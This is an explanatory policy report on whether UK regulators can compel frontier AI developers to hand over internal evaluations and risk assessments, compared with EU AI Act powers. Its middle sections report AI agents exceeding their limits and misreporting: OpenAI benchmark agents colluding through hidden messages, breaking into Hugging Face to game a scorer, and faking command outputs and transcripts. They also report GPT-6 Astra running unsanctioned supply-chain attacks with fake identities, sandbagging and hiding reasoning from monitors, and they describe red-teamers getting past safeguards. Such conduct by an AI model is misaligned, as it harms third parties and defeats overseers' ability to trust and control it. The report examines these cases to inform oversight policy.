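# Compelled disclosure of frontier AI developers' internal test results and risk assessments in the UK

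## What records are at issue, and what can the UK demand today?

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and keep written records of what they find and what they decide to do about it. They publish some of these records but keep most of them private. Compelled disclosure would let a public authority order a developer to hand over the records.

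No UK body can currently compel developers to disclose internal test results and risk assessments for the general purpose of judging whether a frontier model is safe. The issue became more urgent in 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. In one of them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Developers' internal records are an obvious place to look for early signs of such behaviour.

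### The records one model leaves behind

Suppose a developer trains a model over several months and then releases it to the public. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and runs internal evaluations on them. An internal evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, run by the developer or by someone else at its direction. Many of the early evaluations are capability tests, which measure what the model can do.

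Suppose the developer sets the model 40 hacking exercises. With one attempt at each and no tools, the model solves 9. Another team then lets it write and run code, trains it further on similar exercises and allows it 20 attempts at each exercise, and it solves 21. This extra effort is called elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and repeated attempts to draw out the most a model can do in a test. Both scores are genuine, so a reader needs to know how much elicitation was done to interpret either one. Each run also produces a configuration file, transcripts of the model's actions, a table of scores and, often, staff discussions about which runs to discard because a tool broke. These are underlying records, as are the drafts and decision papers from later stages.

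After adding safeguards to a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, the developer asks people to try to defeat them. A red-team report records these and other deliberate attempts to make a model fail. It might list the tricks that got past the refusals, how many hours each took to find, and which ones engineers have since blocked. Red-teaming by outside contractors still counts as internal evaluation if the developer chose the targets and set the terms.

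The developer then draws the results together in a risk assessment, a written judgement of how likely and severe the harms from the model are and what reduces them. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Here the main claim might be that offering the model through the developer's own website will not give a novice meaningful help with a cyber attack. Narrower claims would support it: the model refuses such requests, experienced attackers need days to get round the refusals, and staff spot and close the accounts of people who try. The evidence for each claim is a test or a log. If the developer later lets customers download the model and run it on their own machines, staff can no longer stop misuse by closing accounts, so the developer has to build the argument again.

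Unlike a risk assessment, which can conclude that the danger is too high, a safety case is written to support a conclusion, so its reader should expect to see the favourable evidence first.

Shortly before release, the executives who make the decision receive a release decision paper (companies have their own names for it). It sets out the options, such as releasing the model, delaying it or restricting it to selected customers, along with the main test results and any objections from staff. On release day the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards using a selection from the internal records. The card might give the score of 21 but omit the score of 9, or omit both and state only that the model fell below the company's threshold for serious cyber risk. After release, the developer keeps logs of misuse, incident reports and the results of repeat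 tests.

### Statements, records and outside tests

Outsiders can judge the imaginary model using three kinds of evidence. The first is what the developer says in the system card, a press release or a letter to a minister. The second is the developer's records, meaning material that staff produced in the course of their work before anyone outside asked for it. The third is the results of tests by outsiders. Strictly speaking, testing is independent only if a body other than the developer both designs and runs it.

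A developer's statements, its test logs and an outside body's results can disagree without anyone lying. The developer may state, accurately, that the model stayed under its threshold of 24 exercises out of 40. The logs may show that staff discarded five runs, two of which would have crossed the threshold. An outside body with a fortnight's access and its own set of exercises may get a lower score than the developer did because it had less time for elicitation. Risk assessments and safety cases are harder to classify because they are both internal records and the developer's own claims. A regulator that obtains a risk assessment learns what the company believed on a certain date, but still has to find out whether the company was right.

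### Information notices and the regulators that can use them

An information notice is a legally binding demand from a regulator for specified documents or answers by a deadline. An Act of Parliament must create the power to send one and set out who can receive it and for what purposes. The regulator explains in the notice why it needs the information. A company that ignores the notice or knowingly gives a false answer risks a fine, and some Acts add criminal offences.

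The wording of a notice affects what evidence the regulator gets. If the regulator asks for all results of cyber tests on a model since March, the developer has to hand over existing records. If it asks how dangerous the model is, it gets a newly written statement, though the developer can be penalised if that statement is false.

Several UK regulators already have such powers. In a written answer in February 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety law among the existing rules that apply to AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Financial regulators can also use the critical third parties regime, which covers suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial sector. The table shows what would bring an AI developer under each regulator's powers.

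| Regulator | What brings a developer within reach | What the regulator can look into |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commission | Handling personal data | Compliance with data protection law |
| Competition and Markets Authority | A competition investigation, merger or market review | Effects on competition and consumers |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | A formal inquiry or investigation | Discrimination and human rights |
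| Ofcom | Running a service that the Online Safety Act 2023 covers | Illegal content and harm to children on that service |
| Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority | Designation by the Treasury as a critical third party | The systemic services it supplies to finance |

These bodies can demand records only for narrow purposes. None of them could demand the results of the 40 hacking exercises merely to learn how good the model is at hacking. The Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026), could ask about the exercises if the developer had used real people's data in them or if the model had exposed such data. In its call for evidence of 8 October, the Commission said it expects organisations to be able to tell when an AI agent is operating and to limit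 what it can access (Legal 500, *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law*, 2026). A developer's records of agents behaving badly might well be relevant to that, but only so far as personal data were at stake.

The financial route is even narrower. The Treasury has recently designated five more critical third parties, but the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* explains that oversight covers only the systemic services these firms provide to the financial sector. The government expects the number of designations to stay small. The most relevant use of notices so far has been Ofcom's, to demand companies' own risk assessments under the Online Safety Act.

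### AISI tests by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK body that knows most about frontier models, has none of these powers. It is a government body, founded in 2023, that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator and cannot serve an information notice. A Budget package gives it £120 million, according to another edition of the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. An Associated Press report on WSOC-TV puts the annual budget of its US counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

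AISI's legal footing is weak. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko described it as a unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that a future government could repurpose or close overnight. He had proposed a Private Member's Bill to make AISI an independent statutory body with testing, evaluation and advisory functions, but the Bill was not drawn in the ballot for parliamentary time. In the same debate, Lord Watson of Invergowrie said the government had committed in the 2024 King's Speech to binding regulation of the developers of the most powerful models, but that the legislation had not appeared almost two years later.

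Voluntary access has still produced results. Lord Tarassenko told the House that AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, for safety testing. Lord Young of Acton took Anthropic's decision to refer the model to AISI as evidence that companies have a commercial reason to put safety first. One company's choice about one model is weak evidence for this, because another developer could decide otherwise. Lord Young also warned that more rules would favour large incumbents with compliance departments.

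Access was then disrupted for a different reason. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that on 8 July its chair, Liam Byrne, put it to ministers that the United States had recently delayed British access to particular advanced models. Testing had resumed by 12 October. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes this as the reversal of a White House ban after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Infosecurity Magazine names Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models AISI was then testing.

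The episode shows how little AISI can insist on, but it is a weaker argument for information notices than it first appears. The US government was the barrier, and a UK notice would have put an American developer under conflicting demands from two governments. The access AISI regained was also to models, which provides the kind of evidence an outsider can gather. No UK law obliges a developer to show AISI its own logs, drafts or decision papers, though it may choose to share some. The Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the Commons committee, which called in November for a separate statutory regulator, also found that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation.

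### What the government announced in October

On 12 October the government published a set of measures alongside a speech by Narayan in London. Four of the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) bear on developers' evidence. Ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including against the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. They would also look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could come to light. AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The government would support AI verification, a young field concerned with checking whether claims about how developers built, tested and assessed their systems are accurate.

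Narayan also asked the companies to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, to investigate unexpected behaviour, and to withhold a system whose risks they cannot adequately control. Any evidence of whether a company does these things would be in its staff messages, test logs and release decision papers, which the announcement gave no one a right to see.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, made this complaint to ITPro that day: "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers." She added that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that the duty might fall on the operators of essential services, as the victims, rather than on AI companies.

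### The amendment to the Cyber Bill

A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill updates rules that have required Britain's most critical services to protect their computer systems since 2018. It extends those rules to data centres and managed IT providers and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October. The amendment's stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry are to follow. The government also promised to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance,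 which includes the United States.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could fall within scope as a critical supplier under the Bill if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. On this reading, an agent that tries to steal secrets and fails causes no incident, and any report of it would be voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, he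 replied that he might have to write to her.

Both are opinion pieces, and Miller, whose firm monitors AI agents, has a commercial interest in stronger rules. The two accounts may also be compatible, since ministers could have a power to gather information after an incident and a separate way to bring a few developers under continuing supervision as suppliers. Secondary legislation will probably settle how much of Smith's reading proves correct. On either account, the Bill concerns the security of essential services, so it would seem not to cover a developer's tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or the decision paper for a model that no essential service uses.

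Smith also raises the risk of driving developers away, citing Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. This happened while the UK had no frontier AI statute, so it is weak evidence about what a disclosure power would do.

The amendment addresses Polo's complaint by providing at least the outline of a power. It leaves the timetable to later rules, and it is still unclear whether a developer would have to provide anything before an incident.

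### The Prime Minister's four safeguards

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair select committees, that AI was nearing a point at which it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four safeguards on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
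- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The safeguards on openness and independent checks correspond closely to disclosure and outside testing, but neither is yet a legal duty. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the openness safeguard as "requiring" developers to be transparent, but 10 Downing Street writes that the Prime Minister has asked companies to be transparent and has offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and said that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the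 next G20 meeting in Miami. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* casts doubt on that timetable, given his first four months in office.

Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that developers are unlikely to open up voluntarily and that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The article, dated 1 December, still described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as "upcoming" and a National Cyber Action Plan as expected the following week.

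## What can a developer's records show that outside testing cannot, and the reverse?

The case for giving a UK regulator access to developers' records depends on what the records would add to the tests AISI already runs. An outside test measures one version of a model, for a limited time, in conditions the tester chose. The developer's records cover many versions over months, but the developer chose what to test and what to write down.

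### What only the developer can see

Developers test a model many times before anyone outside receives a copy. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI voluntarily announced that internal evaluations over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at the critical level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A regulator with access to the logs behind the August announcement would have known of the possible risk almost four weeks before the release.

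A developer also knows what is in its model's training data. A good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, means little if that data contained the answers. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of hacking skill, OpenAI worried that this had happened and built a private benchmark from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester can also write new tasks, but only someone with the training data can check whether it contains the old ones.

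Red-team reports record failures that the developer has since fixed. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it re-ran jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing to make sure Astra resisted them. Someone who tests only the finished model can see that these attacks fail, but not how many once worked or how long the fixes took. A safeguard that needed forty fixes in a month deserves less trust than one that needed two, even if both now pass the same test.

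Internal deployment, meaning the developer's own use of a model, is harder still for outsiders to examine. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose which tasks they give such models, how long the models work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also propose disclosing who has access and whether anyone has tried to make the models fool the systems that monitor them. A copy of the model would not help a tester answer most of these questions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might prefer not to admit to high autonomy or light supervision, since doing so could attract regulators. The paper does not survey the records developers keep, so developers may not yet record some of this information.

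Records can also show what a company knew when it made a decision. A test can measure how dangerous a model is, but it cannot show whether a safety researcher objected to the release, what reply she received, or what reasons executives gave for going ahead.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, investigators had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own material. Hugging Face detected the intruders, disclosed the breach and cut off their access, but it could not tell from its logs why they had come or how they had organised themselves.

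Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its agents behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

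Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the benchmark made impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them for signs of cheating, though OpenAI was not running any such check.

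The investigators drew these findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a copy of the message store. OpenAI held both. An outside test probably could not have replaced them. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no outside body could have bought access to it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and the investigators could not query it, so the logs were the main evidence of how it had behaved.

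The logs and OpenAI's answers also show that there was a warning before the attack. According to the web version of the investigation published by Redwood Research, agents gained administrator access on 26 June to an internal store of software packages, which they were already using to leave each other messages. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of 8 July, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

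A regulator would want to know who approved the restart and what they had read first. An outside test could not reveal this, and this investigation did not. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. None covered how effective the company's safeguards and its own inquiry were, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The answers would also have to come from the developer's own records, in this case its training records.

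Raw logs were also hard to use in this case. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also faked the output of some of its own commands. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A regulator that received such files by information notice would face the same difficulties, perhaps without being able to question the developer's researchers, as the investigators could with nine at OpenAI. One of the nine pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases,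 which could explain why they took orders from each other.

The investigators were only partly independent. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, nothing it removed was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting researchers in again affected some judgement calls in drafting. They stand by their findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI.

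### What outside testers add

Outside testers are most useful for finding weaknesses the developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also let AISI and its US counterpart test versions of their safeguards that were not public. The government testers found ways round these safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. In both cases the developers had already tested their own defences, or at least had every opportunity to, but their records presumably did not mention these weaknesses because their staff had not found them.

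Outsiders also use different tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, set Astra objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the hardest, where neither model solved anything, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. It also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. These results make Astra look less capable than its ExploitBench score does, but they also confirm that the danger has risen.

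A government tester may have knowledge that no company has. AISI built its harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers the hardest of them, a well-defended business network called Zero Energy in which the designers had not planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It is not clear how much classified knowledge, if any, went into the design. Government knowledge would probably matter more in testing for biological and nuclear weapons, where a developer may not know which information is dangerous.

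An outside body can also run the same test on many companies' models. In 2026 AISI compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. According to a post on AISI's blog, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on AISI's cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Making the same comparison from developers' files would mean reconciling several companies' tests, which have different tasks, budgets and scoring rules. Comparing scores is difficult even within one company. OpenAI warns in its system card that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and tests change.

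### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are the clearest recent example of an outside result that differs from the developer's own. AISI tested the model before its release and published the results on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and used other language models to simulate everything around it, so that no action reached a real system. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the automated filters that block unsanctioned hacking, to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

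AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software they rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in only 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the attacks became occasional but did not stop. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

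OpenAI had published evidence on what looks like the same question, and it showed Astra behaving better than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI's evidence showed Astra behaving worse. For Astra's launch, OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The system card also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

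Both results can be accurate, because the scenarios differed and a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of situation but not in another. This is more likely if the developer trained the model with a known incident in mind and then tested it on something similar. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how one of them related to training and to the incident. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. Some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may come from attacks that Sol would have attempted but could not finish.

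Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary of the launch, already mentioned that AISI had seen out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases even with explicit instructions, so OpenAI did not hide the outside finding. But without AISI's test, OpenAI's figure of 0% would have badly misled readers about how Astra behaves in other settings. Finding out why the two results differ would require the transcripts of OpenAI's runs and records of what Astra was trained on, which OpenAI has.

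### Weak elicitation

Neither developers' records nor outside tests reliably measure the most a model can do. Gaps like the one between the imaginary model's hacking scores of 9 and 21 also appear in real tests. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be moving. A low score may therefore reflect a shortage of time or money, whoever ran the test. In a developer's records, it may also mean that the developer was not eager to find a higher one, since crossing a threshold brings costly safeguards. OpenAI's August announcement is evidence against assuming this of every developer, because the company itself disclosed that it might have crossed a threshold.

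Testers usually run one agent at a time within a fixed budget, so their tests leave out what agents can do by working together. Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents shared discoveries, some of them over several days, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. A score for a single agent would have understated what the group could do, whether the developer or an outside tester measured it.

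Tests can also become too easy for new models. The cyber test Zero Energy was supposed to challenge them for several months, but the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. Once a model passes a test every time, the test gives only a minimum for its ability. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the risk to the public, but it doesn't change the estimate of what the model can do if someone gets round those safeguards.

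Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if the model exploits a loophole in the test. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Anyone who sees only the scores, in a system card or an outside report, could mistake cheating for ability.

### Models that notice the test

Test awareness also limits both developers' records and outside testing. A model may notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as a company with no history or a reply that looks automated, and behave differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

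AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result, and this could bias the result in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in reality, or it may attack more freely because it treats the victims as imaginary. The second explanation is less reassuring because the Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test and still attacked a real company.

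Reading the model's reasoning helps less than it used to. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers instructed it to, although in OpenAI's alignment tests it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not notice one, whether the transcript comes from OpenAI or from AISI.

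Developers can partly get round the problem by watching models do real work. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra-based models with tools inside the company, and when it released Astra it extended similar monitoring to customers. These logs are closer to the behaviour that matters than any staged exercise, but they cover only what people have asked the model to do so far, and they stay with the developer.

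Outside testers can also create the danger they are trying to measure. In a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI's account of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI had enabled live internet access without telling the agents how they could use it, and AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause. AISI, the outside tester, held the decisive logs in this case and intends to have METR review the incident.

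### Which source answers which question

The table sets out which source gives the better answer to the questions a regulator is likely to ask about a model.

| Question | Better source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How did earlier versions behave, including during training? | Records | Outsiders rarely receive those versions |
| Had the model seen the test tasks before? | Records | The answer lies in the training data |
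| Which safeguards failed, and how long did repairs take? | Records | A finished model reveals only the current state |
| How does the developer use the model internally? | Records | Having a copy of the model does not reveal this |
| Why did the company release or restart, and who objected? | Records | Only decision papers, messages and staff can tell |
| What happened in an incident, and why? | Records, with outsiders reading them | Whoever ran the agents holds the logs |
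| Do the safeguards survive attacks the developer did not think of? | Outside tests | The developer's files contain only the attacks it tried |
| How does the model compare with those of other companies? | Outside tests | One tester can apply the same conditions to all |
| Could the model help with threats that involve secret knowledge? | Outside tests by a government body | Company staff may not know what to look for |
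| Does the developer's good result hold in other settings? | Outside tests | Astra scored 0% in OpenAI's test and 29.2% in AISI's |
| What is the most the model can do? | Both | Each credible score is a minimum, so the higher one counts |
| Will the model behave as well in use as in tests? | Neither alone | Logs of real use help most, but they cover only past tasks |

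## What must developers already hand over under EU and US state law?

The European Union already has much of the power that the UK is debating. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to demand developers' records, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse or mislead it. California also requires regular reports, but they are much less detailed. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted one that also requires annual audits from 2028.

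### What the EU requires developers to write down

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under Article 53, these companies must keep technical documentation about the model, including how they developed it, and give it to the AI Office on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

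Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Its documentation must also cover the tests and their results, so the file for the imaginary model with the 40 hacking exercises would have to describe the testing methods and give the scores. The AI Office would not automatically receive the transcripts or the staff discussion about which runs to discard.

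Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies can sign it or show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

A signatory with a systemic-risk model gives the AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes at a high level how the company manages risk. The Safety and Security Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), Model Reports contain granular evaluation results and describe what the model can do. The Model Report combines much of what a risk assessment and a safety case would contain, and neither California nor New York requires anything as detailed.

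The Code still leaves much to the developer's judgement. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their earlier case for safety, but they make that assessment themselves. A developer that fine-tunes a model every week and gives it new tools every month could treat each change as too small to require an update, even if the model ends up far more capable than the one in the report.

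### How the Commission can demand more

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission in the wording in force since July 2026, lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies. The Act does not list what this additional information may include. Test logs, drafts and release decision papers would probably qualify if the Commission could explain why it needed them. Each request must relate to compliance with the Act, state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to make a request.

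The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, and to one that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If the Commission asked for every score on the hacking exercises and the developer sent only the 21, the reply would be incomplete even though nothing in it was false. Outside lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

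If the records are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also go straight to testing when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training that make the model work), its source code and the computers that host it, along with every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluators' activity. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

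The same regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for documents restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

On paper, this goes well beyond anything AISI can insist on, but the Commission is still preparing to use it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on information from providers.

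### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. A law-firm article on Mondaq that gives the date as 29 August therefore cannot be right.

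The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It asked a smaller group, which it did not name or count, about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that this group included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and that the Commission had left out others because it had been in close contact with them for months. The figure of 30 covers only the copyright questions, though some reports apply it to all the requests.

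The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them, covered four matters:

- how the developer protects its models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors a model's use after release

These questions are mostly about procedures, and a developer could answer all of them without giving the AI Office any test scores. However, Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, which include testing.

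The AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer misleads the Commission. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggested that a similar distinction between simple requests and requests by formal decision applies to AI, and noted that it was not public which kind OpenAI and Anthropic had received.

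The Act's wording clearly points to a binding duty. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request to the provider of a general-purpose model, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply and does not require the Commission to adopt a formal decision first. Mondaq explains that non-binding requests apply when the AI Office supervises AI systems, meaning products built on models, under Article 75. Euractiv also reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but says a company risks a fine only after ignoring a second request. Article 101 does not require a second request, so this is probably how the Commission plans to use its discretion. No court has ruled on the point.

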